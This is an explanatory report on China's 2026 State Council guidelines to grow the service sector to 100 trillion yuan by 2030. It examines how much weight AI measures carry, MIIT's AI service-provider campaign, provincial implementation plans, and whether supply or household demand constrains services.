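# China's 2026 plan to use AI in building a 100 trillion yuan service sector

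## The April 2026 guidelines and their background

On 21 April 2026 China's State Council, the cabinet, published a policy document that set a target of 100 trillion yuan a year for the service sector by 2030. The document is titled "Opinions on Promoting the Expansion and Quality Improvement of the Service Industry" (State Council document No. 7 of 2026), and English-language coverage mostly calls it the guidelines. The government's English summary, gov.cn's *China to expand capacity, improve quality of service sector* (2026), converts the target to $14.58 trillion. Services already made up 57.7% of GDP in 2025 and around half of all employment, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to improve capacity, quality of service sector* (2026).

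A day later, the business news outlet Caixin, in *China Unveils AI-Driven Plan to Build $14 Trillion Service Sector by 2030* (2026), described artificial intelligence and smart coding tools as the centre of the strategy. Neither of the two official summaries mentions AI. They list areas such as logistics, elderly care, tourism, software and health, roughly in the document's order. All three outlets were working from the same text, so some of this wide gap is probably because they were writing for different readers. The type of document and its origins also partly explain the gap.

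### What counts as a service

Chinese statisticians define the service sector as all economic activity outside farming, forestry, fishing, mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction. It includes banks, barbers, trucking companies, software companies and municipal tax offices. The usual measure of the sector's size is value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in. The total value added of all sectors is roughly GDP.

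The target uses the looser phrase "total scale", but officials seem to mean value added. *Central and Local Governments Step Up the Expansion and Upgrading of Services* (Shanghai Securities News, 2026) reports that the planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), puts the total scale for 2025 at 80.9 trillion yuan. The statistics bureau's newspaper, China Information News (2026), reported that services value added passed 80 trillion yuan for the first time in 2025.

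The State Council divides the service sector into producer services, which firms sell mainly to other businesses, and consumer services, which go mainly to households. Producer services include logistics, software, research and design, and consulting. Consumer services include elderly care, childcare, health care, tourism and home help. A single firm can provide both, as when a courier company delivers machine parts to a factory and groceries to a flat.

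Chinese planners value producer services largely for what they do for factories. An earlier set of NDRC opinions, *Accelerating the High-Quality Development of Manufacturing Services* (2021), defines "manufacturing services" as producer services aimed at manufacturers, and describes them as low in quality, not specialised enough and of little help in moving industry up the value chain. The 2026 guidelines likewise call for producer services as a whole to become more specialised and move towards the high end of the value chain. The State Council wants consumer services to offer quality, variety and convenience.

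### What State Council opinions can compel

"Opinions" are a standard type of Chinese government document in which a higher body tells lower ones what to pursue. The State Council (2026) addressed this one to the provincial governments and its own ministries and agencies, all of which answer to it. Because opinions are not statutes, the text places no new legal duty on hospitals, banks or software companies, and regulators cannot fine a firm for failing to expand.

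Official labels fit this reading. Shanghai's English-language portal lists another set of opinions from the same month, the General Office of the State Council's *Deepening the Reform of the Investment Approval System* (2026), under "National Policy", effective nationwide from the date of issue. Chongqing's city government labels its own plan for carrying out the guidelines, the *Chongqing Action Plan for Expanding and Upgrading Services (2026–2027)* (2026), an "administrative normative document". Under Chinese rules, such a document may not create penalties or licences, or add to the duties of citizens and firms, without a basis in law. So to change how firms behave, officials have to follow up with money, procurement, licensing changes or regulation.

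The opinions require successive levels of local government to write their own plans, and these set numerical targets. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government (2026) aims for about 6 trillion yuan in services value added by 2030. The *Songjiang District Implementation Plan for Expanding and Upgrading Services* (2026), written by a Shanghai district under the city's plan, sets a target of more than 150 billion yuan in revenue at the district's larger service firms and lists the offices responsible for each task. The data bureau, the economic commission and the science and technology commission share the task on AI and software. Chongqing's target is 2.2 trillion yuan of value added by 2027. The *Suihua Action Plan for Expanding and Upgrading Services* (2026), from a city in the north-eastern farming province of Heilongjiang, cites both the State Council's document and the province's and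 sets a target of 73 billion yuan by 2030, with growth of about 5% a year.

Local governments have considerable discretion within this chain. Chongqing's producer-services chapter opens with "AI plus software", while Suihua's opens with farm services (machinery, grain drying and advice to smallholders). Some targets are in value added and others in revenue, and their end years differ, so there is no simple way to add them up and check whether they reach 100 trillion yuan.

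### How the guidelines came about

Two lines of policy meet in the guidelines, one about AI and one about services.

The AI policy behind the guidelines dates from August 2025, when the State Council (2025) issued opinions on "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. The opinions have the same legal form as the guidelines and cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. By 2027 the State Council wants AI broadly integrated with all six, and more than 70% uptake of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. (An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.) By 2030 it wants uptake above 90% and the "intelligent economy" to be an important source of growth. By 2035 China is to have fully entered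 a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society.

The sentence that sets these percentages does not specify whether they are shares of people, firms or machines. It also does not separate devices from agents, and a phone with a built-in assistant is much easier to spread than an agent that does a clerk's work. A high figure on the 2027 target would therefore be weak evidence that service firms had changed how they operate.

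The line of policy on services is longer, and it moved quickly in early 2026. Xinhua's *China issues work plan to foster new growth drivers in service consumption* (2026) reported that the State Council's General Office published a work plan in January on household spending on services, including transport, domestic help and online audiovisual services. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*, China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, followed in March and devotes its sixth chapter to services.

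That chapter is in the part of the plan on building a modern industrial system, between a chapter on emerging and future industries and one on infrastructure. Raising consumption comes much later, in chapter 15. AI and digital technology have their own part, chapters 12 to 14, which begins with computing power, algorithms and data. This layout suggests that the planners see services primarily as an industry to build up, and AI as a general tool for the whole economy. Trivium China, a policy research firm, makes a similar point about the April document in *State Council sets RMB 100 trillion goal for the services sector* (2026), where it refers to an "industrial policy makeover".

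China's leadership held its first national conference on the service sector in Beijing on 7 and 8 April. A video link connected it to every province, and central ministries, state financial institutions and some large state companies also took part. China Information News (2026) carried the official account. Officials read out an instruction in which Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary and China's president, called for an emphasis on demand to drive the sector, reform, technology to enable it, and openness and cooperation. Premier Li Qiang called for more digital and intelligent technology in services, more standards, closer integration with other industries and a more international sector. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang closed with a list of tasks that included technology services, logistics, finance and everyday services for residents.

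Most of this reappears in the guidelines, some of it word for word. The opening section includes Xi's four emphases and the phrases about specialisation and the high end of the value chain. Li's four directions became the heading of one part. Trivium describes the release as formalising what the conference decided. The guidelines were published only thirteen days after the conference ended, which suggests that drafting was well advanced before the delegates met.

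The conference helps show how much weight AI carries, because it reveals what the leaders chose to stress when they spoke about services in general. The published account of their remarks does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The nearest terms are "technology as an enabler" and *shuzhi*, a compound of "digital" and "intelligent". The leaders certainly meant *shuzhi* to include AI, but the term also covers other digital tools, such as booking systems.

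After the guidelines were published, Shen Zhulin, a deputy head of the NDRC, led a press conference on 28 April with officials from the industry, culture and commerce ministries. Shen promised reform to remove barriers, new technology, more opening up and fiscal support, according to Xinhua's *China steps up efforts to improve capacity, quality of service sector* (2026). Ke Jixin, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), announced a dedicated "AI plus software" campaign. MIIT oversees software and much of AI industrial policy.

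### Inside the document

The guidelines contain 20 measures, according to *Aiming at a 100-Trillion Market* (2026) by Wen Xin of the news site Huanqiu. Ten of them each cover a single field, six in producer services and four in consumer services. The table is based on the summary in *Expanding and Upgrading Services Becomes a Pillar of the Economy* (2026) by Guo Zhen, an analyst at Xinhua's economic information service.

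| Field | Main contents |
|---|---|
| **Producer services** | |
| Science and technology services | Industrial design, intellectual property, technology transfer, testing and certification; pilot-testing platforms, including national bases for AI applications |
| Modern logistics | Freight that combines rail, road and water; renewal of old warehouses; cold storage |
| Software and information services | Industrial software, AI, big data, cloud computing |
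| Supply chain finance | Loans, payment and insurance for manufacturers |
| Energy-saving and environmental services | Carbon reduction, pollution control, recycling |
| Business services | Consulting, exhibitions, law, accounting, recruitment |
| **Consumer services** | |
| Residents' services | Home help, property management, appliance repair, neighbourhood shops |
| Elderly care and childcare | Affordable places, community facilities, staff training |
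| Health services | Better spread of good doctors, online consultation, rehabilitation, health insurance |
| Culture, tourism and sport | Local heritage, rural tourism, immersive attractions |

The first field, "science and technology services", is a specific industry rather than technology in general. China Daily's *Word of the Day* (2026) defines it as the industry that supplies expertise at every stage of innovation, so that research results turn into products efficiently.

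These ten fields leave out large parts of the service sector. Retail, real estate, education and public administration have no heading, but their value added still counts towards the 100 trillion yuan. In the coastal province of Zhejiang, wholesale and retail alone make up more than 20% of services, as Guo Jiali of China National Radio reported in *Service-Sector Upgrading Gathers Speed* (2026).

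Four more measures apply across the fields and correspond to Li's four directions: shifting to digital and intelligent technology, writing standards, integrating services with advanced manufacturing and modern agriculture, and expanding international opening and cooperation. The last includes wider trials of foreign entry in telecommunications, biotechnology and hospitals.

Judging by headings alone, AI clearly falls under two of the 20 measures, the one on software and the one on digital and intelligent technology, and partly under a third through the testing bases. Headings are a crude guide to priorities, since the software measure could end up with more money and official attention than everything on tourism. But the goals also give AI little prominence. For 2030, the State Council sets one figure, the 100 trillion yuan, alongside unquantified aims: a better structure, more "China Service"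 brands and a stronger "sense of gain" among the public. It sets no figure for AI there. Figures for AI appear in the earlier AI Plus opinions.

By this count, the remaining six measures are supporting policies. Wen notes that the State Council tells governments to remove unreasonable standards and restrictions and to develop both large "backbone" firms and small family businesses. The finance clauses are more specific. GMT8 Press's *State Council* (2026), a news bulletin on one of them, lists temporary interest subsidies on loans to small and medium-sized private firms in producer services, central-bank lending programmes for service consumption and elderly care, and long-term care insurance. A second GMT8 Press bulletin covers loans against inventory, orders and warehouse receipts, and a third covers a call for more investment in intangible assets such as software, research and data.

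These clauses address a real difficulty. Service firms tend to own little that banks will take as collateral, Li Jun of the commerce ministry's research academy told the Economic Information Daily in *Support for Inputs, Easier Market Entry, Better-Fitted Regulation* (2026). Li wants banks to lend against intellectual property and data instead. The lack of collateral presumably also makes it harder for small firms to borrow to buy AI systems.

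Much of the programme is familiar from its predecessor, the *Outline for the Innovative Development of the Service Industry (2017–2025)*. That document already included the "China Service" brand as an aim and, in a survey of world trends, named AI among the technologies speeding up change in the content and business models of services. By 2026 AI had a national programme with its own adoption targets, and the State Council could ask for specific things, which Caixin lists as intelligent coding tools, support for buying large AI models, and high-quality datasets for individual industries. The large language models behind the first two were not on the market in 2017. The subject's political rank has also risen, with a first national conference and a personal instruction from Xi.

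### Who carries it out

The NDRC coordinates the work through a standing joint conference of ministries on services. At a press conference on 29 September, Li Chunfang, a deputy director of the NDRC's industry department, gave the first tally. The NDRC and 40 departments had drawn up 131 priority tasks for 2026 and 2027, departments had issued 81 supporting measures, and 27 provinces had held their own conferences on services. Wei Yukun and He Xiao reported these figures for Xinhua in *Strengthening Support Across All Factors* (2026), along with Li's statement that more than 60% of the priority work had made clear progress. That statement is the NDRC's assessment of its own work, and "clear progress" is vague. The counts of documents and conferences are more reliable, but they measure administrative activity.

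Several of the 81 measures can be identified. In June the finance and commerce ministries revised the rules for the central fund that subsidises services, as Zhang Aofu and Zhang Jinjing of the rating agency Dagong note in *New Approaches to Reviving Service Assets for State Capital Operating Companies*. The natural resources ministry and the forestry administration issued 12 measures on land and related resources, partly to let service businesses move into disused buildings. In September the central bank and seven other bodies issued 19 measures on finance. At the press conference the central bank reported that medium- and long-term loans to services had grown 6.4% over the year to the end of June, to 76.22 trillion yuan, faster than lending as a whole. All of that growth came before the September measures and most of it before the guidelines, so neither can explain much of it.

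Provinces add their own incentives. Zhejiang has divided the ten national fields into narrower "tracks" and counts AI among the fast-growing ones that it wants to enter early. Shaanxi, in the north-west, issued 15 measures on 11 August. It plans to grade its localities on services, using different criteria for different types of place, and to share banks' losses on loans to service firms. Such grading puts some pressure on officials to act on a document that has no legal force over firms, because their superiors will look at the results.

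The State Council's executive meeting discussed services on 27 March, 9 May, 20 July and 23 October, according to the Shanghai Securities News. In October it called for more support with finance, land, skilled staff and data, and for the removal of hidden barriers to private investors. It also called for more investment in services. Cui Yanxin, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, said investment in the sector fell by 10% in the first three quarters of 2026, a steeper drop than for investment as a whole.

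## The AI measures and how they reach firms

### What the State Council asks for

Most of the guidelines' AI content is in one measure, on software and information services. The Hong Kong financial news site AASTOCKS (2026) summarised it in *Strengthen 6G Technology R&D, Support Procurement of Large Models and Intelligent Agent Services*. The State Council wants to take the AI Plus programme further, speed up the development and use of smart programming tools, support purchases of large models and agent services, and hasten breakthroughs in industrial software. The same measure covers the industry datasets that Caixin mentions. The testing bases for AI applications and the digital upgrading of services come under other measures.

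Smart programming tools are AI systems that write, test and repair code from instructions in ordinary language. The State Council wants firms to develop these tools and to use them more. Software companies would gain first, and other service firms would gain through them. A freight company or a chain of clinics needs programs fitted to its own work, and cheaper programming lets smaller businesses afford them. MIIT seems to reason this way too, since a notice it issued in August links better programming tools to a larger supply of software.

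The clause on purchases concerns demand. A large model learns from huge amounts of text or other data and can then handle many kinds of task. Training one costs far more than almost any hotel or law firm could pay, so these firms buy access from a supplier, or buy an agent service already adapted to a job such as processing invoices. Neither AASTOCKS nor Caixin's *Business Brief (April 22)* (2026) reports a buyer, a sum or a form of support. Trivium China, in *Beijing nudges SOEs to adopt agentic AI* (2026), interprets the clause as a hint to state-owned enterprises. That is plausible because the State Council addressed the document to governments and ministries that own or supervise those enterprises. They can press the enterprises to buy without any new rule or subsidy, while a private hotel chain can ignore a hint.

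Industry datasets are meant to give AI models information that is scarce in public text, such as how a port schedules its cranes or how a hospital codes its bills. They contain cleaned and labelled records that developers can use to adapt a model to an industry and test it there. The National Data Administration issued a plan for such datasets in June, as the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported in *National Data Administration Issues Plan for High-Quality Industry Datasets*. The agency also wants to build up the data-labelling business, from market leaders to fast-growing small firms. Labelling the records is probably easier than obtaining them, because hospitals, banks and shipping lines have legal and commercial reasons not to share them.

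Pilot testing comes between a working prototype and routine use, when engineers find out whether a product works with real equipment, messy data and ordinary staff. Guo's summary for Xinhua's economic information service lists the national testing bases for AI applications next to a network of pilot-testing services for manufacturers, so the State Council may have had factories in mind first. Service firms can use such bases too. Chongqing is developing a national base for AI in human resources services, where a developer could, for instance, test a program that matches applicants to vacancies before an employment agency relies on it.

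Engineers use industrial software to design parts, simulate them and run production lines. It belongs in a plan for services because software companies sell it to manufacturers. Much of this software is older than today's AI, and AI's role is mainly in helping developers make it. Shanghai's municipal government wants developers to work faster by using large models, more computing power and better data management. Another motive is to reduce dependence on foreign products.

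Digital upgrading is the hardest of these requests to define. A restaurant can upgrade digitally by moving its bookings from a paper diary to an app, and a warehouse can do so by putting barcodes on its shelves. Neither change uses AI. How much AI this measure brings will depend on how ministries and local governments interpret it.

### How central AI is

Caixin described AI and smart programming tools as central to the strategy, while the government's English summary on gov.cn did not mention AI. The omission proves little, because the summary follows the document's headings. Its phrase about innovation in software and information services covers everything under that heading, just as its phrase about logistics covers cold storage and rail freight. The summary gives detail mainly on opening up, the part a foreign investor would look for.

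Caixin's emphasis may also partly reflect who its readers are. Trivium China covered the same document in two bulletins on 22 April. The general bulletin opened with the 100 trillion yuan goal, and the technology bulletin opened with the clause on programming tools and purchases. Someone who read only the technology bulletin could easily have mistaken the guidelines for an AI plan.

The plan gives AI a supporting role. The State Council (2026) begins with its aims, which are to support industrial upgrading, meet people's everyday needs and increase employment. AI could serve any of these aims, but technology appears after them, as the third of four emphases, following demand and reform and preceding openness.

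A research institute under MIIT estimates that China's AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year, according to Chu Daye's Global Times article *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the size of the whole service sector, which the NDRC put at 80.9 trillion yuan. This comparison probably overstates AI's share, because estimates of this kind usually count sales, often including hardware, while the services figure seems to be value added. Five more years of 40% growth would bring the AI industry to about 6.5 trillion yuan, still a small part of 100 trillion.

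The State Council wants AI for what other firms can do with it, which AI companies' sales don't measure. A broader measure comes from the *15th Five-Year Plan for the Software and Information Services Industry* (2026), issued by Shanghai's economy and informatization commission. It sets a target of 1.1 trillion yuan of value added from the industry by 2030, around 18% of the roughly 6 trillion yuan that the city wants from all services. The plan is built around AI, but the industry also includes digital content and ordinary software. Even with this broad definition, in a rich city with a strong technology industry, more than four-fifths of planned service output would come from other services.

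Officials have said little about AI when describing the campaign's progress. Li Chunfang of the NDRC reviewed the campaign in the autumn, and Wei Yukun reported the review for Xinhua in *Expansion and Upgrading of Services Advances Strongly Nationwide* (2026). Li said that AI and other new technologies were helping more and more industries, and that investment in intellectual property products (a category that includes software and research) was growing fast, but gave no figures for either. The review included many figures for consumer services: 1,200 museums with longer summer opening hours, more than 30,000 cultural and tourism events, and a 27.8% rise in foreign visitors' spending in the first seven months. This may be partly because museums are easier to count than uses of AI. But the Shanghai Securities News report on the State Council's October meeting did not mention AI at all. Its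 closest reference was to support with data and regulation suited to new kinds of business.

Caixin's description therefore fits the software measure much better than it fits the guidelines as a whole. Without their AI clauses, the guidelines would still cover cold storage, elderly care, trade credit and foreign hospitals. The AI Plus programme began eight months before the guidelines and would continue without them. AI matters most where the two programmes overlap, in software, research and other services that businesses buy. The State Council asks for specific products in these areas, and MIIT has since added numbers.

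### MIIT's notice on AI service providers

On 31 August MIIT's General Office issued its *Notice on a Special Campaign to Cultivate AI Application Service Providers* (2026). The notice's legal basis is the AI Plus programme. MIIT cites two tasks from the State Council's 2025 opinions, cultivating these providers and building a "service chain" around them, but does not cite the guidelines on services. The notice still overlaps heavily with those guidelines, since MIIT also wants better programming tools, more purchases of models and agents, and use of the testing bases.

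MIIT defines an AI application service provider as a firm or institution that plans, installs, runs or secures AI systems for other organisations. Such a provider might help a medium-sized accountancy firm, which can buy access to a large model in minutes but still has to choose a model, connect it to client files, decide which staff may see what, and spot wrong answers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, told Chu that providers combine computing power, models and storage, and can serve clients that could not otherwise afford the investment. Xiang also sees the notice as a sign that Chinese AI has moved from building infrastructure and testing models to putting them to use. One notice is weak evidence for so broad a shift, but it does show that MIIT now thinks the difficulty is in putting AI to use.

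The campaign starts with each region surveying the providers on its territory, including centrally owned state enterprises registered there, and entering them in a local "resource pool". MIIT combines the local pools into a national one, applying standards the notice does not specify, and will publish the result. It wants more than 2,000 providers in the national pool by the end of 2026 and at least 3,000 by the end of 2027. Provinces that host a national pilot zone for AI applications must each reach at least 100 providers by the end of 2027.

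These targets are easier to meet than they look. MIIT left only four months for the first 2,000 companies, too little time to create many new ones, so most must have existed already. For example, a software company that has supplied chatbots to call centres for years counts once it is added to the list. MIIT could therefore meet both targets even if no more restaurants, clinics or warehouses used AI. A published list would still help buyers find suppliers, especially outside the big cities.

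MIIT also asks each region to form, in principle, at least ten "AI application service groups". A provider leads each group, with two or more partners from its supply chain, so that a customer can get the model, the data work and the computing power as one package. If all 31 mainland provinces comply, there will be at least 310 groups with at least 930 memberships, though one firm might belong to several groups. MIIT wants providers to build small standard products that are quick to install for tasks that many customers share. It also wants them to send engineers to work at the customer's premises, which American software companies call forward deployment.

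Two of MIIT's ideas address customers' reluctance to be the first to buy a product. Under a first-purchase scheme, a public body or large firm agrees to be an early customer for a product with no sales record, which gives later customers a working example to inspect. Under risk compensation, a public fund typically bears part of the loss if a supported purchase or loan goes bad. MIIT wants regions to use both methods to increase purchases of large models, agents and tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers often charge for a model's work. However, it only asks regions to "explore" the methods, sets no budget, and does not specify whose losses a fund would cover or what share.

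The main financial tool on the supply side is the computing voucher, through which a public authority pays part of a firm's bill for computing power. MIIT tells regions to help providers use these vouchers and connect to the national computing network. Providers should also get trial access to data, models and agents from earlier MIIT campaigns. These measures lower the cost of developing a product. Customers benefit only if providers pass the saving on, which is more likely where several providers compete for the same work.

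The notice includes mild security and ethics duties. MIIT wants regional authorities to "guide" providers to build network security, data security, ethical governance and compliance into development, installation and use, so that they prevent problems instead of reacting to them. Authorities should also promptly warn providers of risks and incidents in AI hardware and software. The notice does not provide for inspections, a test for entry to the pool or penalties. China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information apply to these firms whether or not they join. The notice does not specify who is responsible for a failure. If an agent in a clinic exposes patients' records, the model's developer, the provider that installed the agent and the clinic could each blame the others.

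Regional officials face firmer demands than firms do. They had to send MIIT their pools and groups by 1 December 2026 and must submit a final report by 1 December 2027. MIIT will then assess the whole campaign and favour regions that did well when it decides on other policies and projects. Officials have more reason to fill the list than to check what the listed firms achieve.

### Shanghai, Chongqing and Guangdong

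The provinces and large cities that implement the guidelines have placed AI earlier or later in their plans to suit their own economies. The State Council's guidelines list software third among producer services, after science services and logistics. Shanghai and Chongqing list it first. Guangdong, the southern manufacturing province that includes Shenzhen, covers telecoms, the internet and software in the third chapter of its *Implementation Plan for Expanding and Upgrading Services* (2026), after wholesale, retail, hotels and restaurants, and then finance.

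Shanghai's plan of 25 May applies AI most widely, with seven of its 21 articles naming AI, large models or agents. The article on software calls for large-scale use of industry models and general-purpose agents in manufacturing, finance and other fields. Advertising agencies are to use AI at every stage, from generating ideas to producing images and text, and recruiters are to develop hiring models and automated interviews. The city wants hospitals to have agents that assist with diagnosis and support primary care, running on a platform from which hospitals can rent models as needed. The plan also mentions robots for elderly care. These uses are more concrete than any in the State Council's AI clauses, and several would directly affect patients and job applicants.

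The city also names the offices responsible. Its economy and informatization commission, for example, shares responsibility for the article on software with the propaganda, internet and culture authorities. The central district of Changning followed with its *Three-Year Action Plan for Expanding and Upgrading Services (2026–2028)* (2026). Part of its text on AI closely follows the city's and calls for upgrading industrial software and speeding up work on industry models and agents. Changning also adds a site where developers can train robots in physical surroundings and collect data from their movements. The site turns a national phrase about AI into a specific facility, but it has little to do with most service firms in the district.

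Chongqing's plan is narrower and has more numerical targets. AI appears in five of its 24 articles, and in none of the six on consumer services. By the end of 2027, the city wants 2,000 high-quality datasets for services and 400 "multimodal" agents, which can work with images or sound as well as text. It also wants seven "industry brains" (shared data platforms for a trade) for commerce and more than 650 billion yuan in revenue from software and information services. The plan dates from 6 July 2026, so if the city started from nothing, it would have to complete about 110 datasets and 22 agents a month. That pace suggests that officials will count small or existing datasets. The plan sets no minimum size and no test of use, so an agent that no business runs after its launch could still count toward the 400.

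Chongqing's government also wants suppliers to sell models and agents as a service, which suits small firms because they can pay as they go and stop if they are unhappy with the product. It aims to foster one-person companies too, whose founders can use AI tools for work that once needed several employees.

Guangdong treats AI above all as an industry to build. The software article of its plan covers general and specialised models, AI programming, digital marketing and games. It calls for a leading open-source AI community and new "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, but contains no figures for datasets, agents or users, and no subsidy. Other articles do more for firms that would use AI. They call for nationwide AI platforms for everyday services, faster network connections for AI computing, and leasing companies that rent out computing power as they already rent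 out ships and aircraft. Leasing can spare a firm a large initial purchase, which helps when it has no collateral for a loan.

Shanghai and Chongqing do not repeat the State Council's call to support the procurement of models and agents, and neither does Guangdong's software article. Shanghai comes closest, with vouchers for models as well as computing. MIIT did adopt the State Council's wording, and added tokens to it. This pattern gives some support to Trivium China's reading of the clause as a hint to state-owned enterprises, since such a hint could go through ministries and company supervisors without appearing in a city's plan.

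The local governments differ from MIIT and from each other on security. Shanghai plans "sandbox" regulation for driverless vehicles and health care, which lets firms test new services within limits and under the regulator's supervision. Guangdong treats information security mainly as a business to expand, with products for factory control systems and data, although it also wants banks to use AI in a well-regulated way. Chongqing promises flexible supervision that tolerates new kinds of business.

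### Which measures carry money or a deadline

The clearest subsidy for AI in services comes from Beijing's 2026 scheme, which is separate from the guidelines and predates them. It pays 15% of non-hardware receipts from a first industry-model project, up to 30 million yuan. If a supplier receives 15 million yuan to adapt a model for an insurer, and 5 million of that is for servers, the subsidy is 15% of the remaining 10 million, or 1.5 million. The subsidy reaches its limit at 200 million yuan of eligible receipts, so a project with 300 million gets an effective 10%.

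This design rewards completed sales, which makes it harder to collect money for an agent that nobody wants. It excludes hardware, which steers the money towards software and installation, and it covers only a first project, when the buyer has the most doubts. The weakness is that some of these sales would have happened anyway, and a city cannot easily tell which ones. A large insurer is more likely than a small care home to have bought without the money.

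Shanghai's computing and model vouchers reduce firms' running costs. The city also wants its AI fund of funds, which invests through other funds, to put more into AI professional services. Such a fund buys stakes in promising suppliers and does not directly help businesses such as hairdressers or removal companies. Shanghai also promises to carry out the policy of subsidising interest on loans to key service businesses, and its plan lists several existing city funds. Chongqing promises to keep improving its computing vouchers, use municipal funds and seek money from the central government.

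| Measure | Public money | Number or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **State Council guidelines** | | |
| Programming tools, industrial software, industry datasets | No sum | None |
| Purchases of models and agents | "Support", no sum | None |
| Loan-interest subsidies | Yes, for eligible smaller private firms in producer services; not specific to AI | Temporary |
| **MIIT notice** | | |
| Pool of AI service providers | No budget; successful regions get preference in other schemes | More than 2,000 by end-2026, at least 3,000 by end-2027 |
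| First purchase and risk compensation | Regions to "explore" | None |
| Security and ethics | None | None |
| **Local measures** | | |
| Shanghai: computing and model vouchers, AI fund | Yes, rates not in the plan | None |
| Chongqing: datasets and agents | Computing vouchers, rates not in the plan | 2,000 datasets and 400 agents by end-2027 |
| Guangdong: software article | None | None for AI |
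| Beijing: first industry-model project | 15% of eligible receipts, up to 30 million yuan | 2026 scheme |

Few of the measures come with both money and a deadline. MIIT has set dates and numerical targets but has no budget of its own for the campaign, while Shanghai offers funds and vouchers but has set no date by which a given number of firms should be using AI. None of the numerical targets measures use by customers. The deadlines apply to officials, so a service firm that does not use AI at all breaks no rule and loses only the chance of a subsidy.

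That chance depends heavily on where the firm is. A recruitment agency in Shanghai might get a model voucher and choose among many local providers. A similar agency in a farming city such as Suihua would have to rely more on the national list of providers and on loan subsidies that its bank might not offer.

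## Whether supply or household demand holds services back

Computing vouchers, provider lists and loan subsidies help firms that sell services, or the software companies that equip them. How much they raise output depends on what has been holding the sector back. Chinese planners mainly blame a shortage of good services. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts more weight on households saving a lot and spending little. Researchers in China's own state institutes add that licensing rules and public ownership keep willing providers out. These explanations overlap, since a licensing rule can make a service scarce, but the remedies differ. A shortage calls for investment, while weak demand calls for giving households more money or security. Changing a rule may cost the government almost nothing.

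### The planners' case

Demand for services persistently outpaces supply, Shen Danyang, director of the State Council Research Office, said at a press conference on 5 March, according to Beijing Review's *China's service economy is having its moment* (2026). "Enhancing capacity" therefore means a larger supply of high-quality services from more and stronger firms. "Improving quality" means more professional and standardised work, and less competition among inefficient firms offering the same thing. Officials gave a similar message at the April press conference on the guidelines. Xinhua reported that reaching 100 trillion yuan will require steadily expanding supply to close the gaps with demand.

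The planners think only some services are scarce. A May commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *Strengthening the Foundations for Expanding and Upgrading Services* (2026), described a surplus of low-end services and a shortage of high-end ones, with the worst imbalance in elderly care, childcare and medical care. It also found too few knowledge-intensive firms in business services to help manufacturers much.

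The commerce ministry's research academy says in its *Report on the Development of Service Consumption in China (2025)* (2026) that China has fewer than 30 care beds per 1,000 older people, against 50 to 70 in developed countries. Only 7.86% of young children attended formal childcare, according to a State Council report of September 2024. In health, the academy found many similar providers of check-ups, fitness and physiotherapy, but too little counselling, personalised health management and help with chronic disease. It also blamed outdated standards. Those for home help describe the work so loosely that quality varies widely, and some hotel ratings give more weight to buildings and equipment than to service.

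The figures on care are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem. The number of beds covers only residential care, while government policy is for most old people to live at home with support from their neighbourhood. The childcare figure counts children who attend. The academy takes it as a sign of too few places, but it would also be low if fees were too high or parents preferred to leave children with grandparents. The number of empty places would be a better guide.

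Under the planners' argument, some of China's high household saving could also be a result of poor services. A family that trusts none of the local care homes keeps its money in the bank, but it may start spending that money if a reliable home opens, even with no rise in its income. Caixin's opinion article *Why China Needs a World-Class Service Sector* (2026) makes the related argument that better services would relieve anxieties about things like elderly care and stimulate demand. Technology helps if it makes a good service cheaper or brings it to places with few skilled staff, such as by letting a doctor in Shanghai see a patient in Suihua by video.

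Li Jun, of the commerce ministry's academy, expects home help, elderly care and childcare to grow quickly because so much of the need for them is unmet. Li told the Economic Information Daily that producer services also had room to grow, including supply chain management, research and design, and applications of AI. Li's colleague Cui Yanxin told the Shanghai Securities News that too little investment limits the supply of good services, which keeps households from spending as much as they could. Cui said more investment would create demand and jobs immediately, and later fill gaps in care, culture and design.

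Cui cited the 10% fall in services investment in the first three quarters of 2026. But the service sector includes real estate, so the property slump probably accounts for much of the fall. Services investment in a city can fall when developers stop building flats, even if the city opens more nurseries. Investment in care homes, clinics and design firms would be a better test of Cui's argument.

Retail sales partly support the planners' view. The academy reported that retail sales of services grew 5.5% in 2025, 1.7 percentage points faster than sales of goods, and that online sales of services grew 22%. In the first two months of 2026, sales of services grew 5.6% and sales of goods 2.8%, though a longer Spring Festival holiday helped. But household spending barely shifted toward services in 2025. Spending on services per person rose 4.5%, while total spending per person rose 4.4%. At that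 pace, services' share of household spending would grow by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

### The case for weak household demand

Kevin Yao of Reuters (2026) wrote on the day the guidelines came out that weak consumer demand has held back the economy and that Beijing's measures have not yet turned it around. Services made up 46.1% of consumption per person in 2025, compared with roughly 70% in the United States. Household consumption was around 40% of the Chinese economy. In China Daily's *Stronger services to inject more impetus* (2026), the economist Wang Yiming compared this with 68% in the United States, 55% in Japan and 52% in the European Union. Wang also put China about 8 percentage points below the average for upper-middle-income countries.

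Services make up 46.1% of household spending in China, and household spending equals 40% of GDP. Chinese households therefore spend about 18% of GDP on services, compared with about 48% in the United States. If they divided their spending between goods and services as Americans do, without spending more in total, the figure would be 28%. If they kept their present mix but consumption rose to Japan's share of GDP, it would be about 25%. Better services and higher total spending could therefore each make a large difference. These numbers are rough, partly because American statistics count as household spending the medical care that insurers and the government pay for.

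Differences within China are consistent with both explanations. Wang notes that services already make up more than half of household consumption in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and around 60% in some cities. People in these cities have higher incomes, which fits the demand explanation, but they also have better hospitals, theatres and nurseries to spend money on, which fits the planners' view that supply is the constraint.

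The IMF wants total spending to rise, and attributes much of its weakness to housing in the *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its regular review of the economy. Housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, and unsold homes amounted to about 30 months of sales. Many families hold much of their wealth in flats, so falling prices make them poorer, and some have paid for homes that developers never finished. The IMF found that households were still saving a larger share of their income than before the pandemic.

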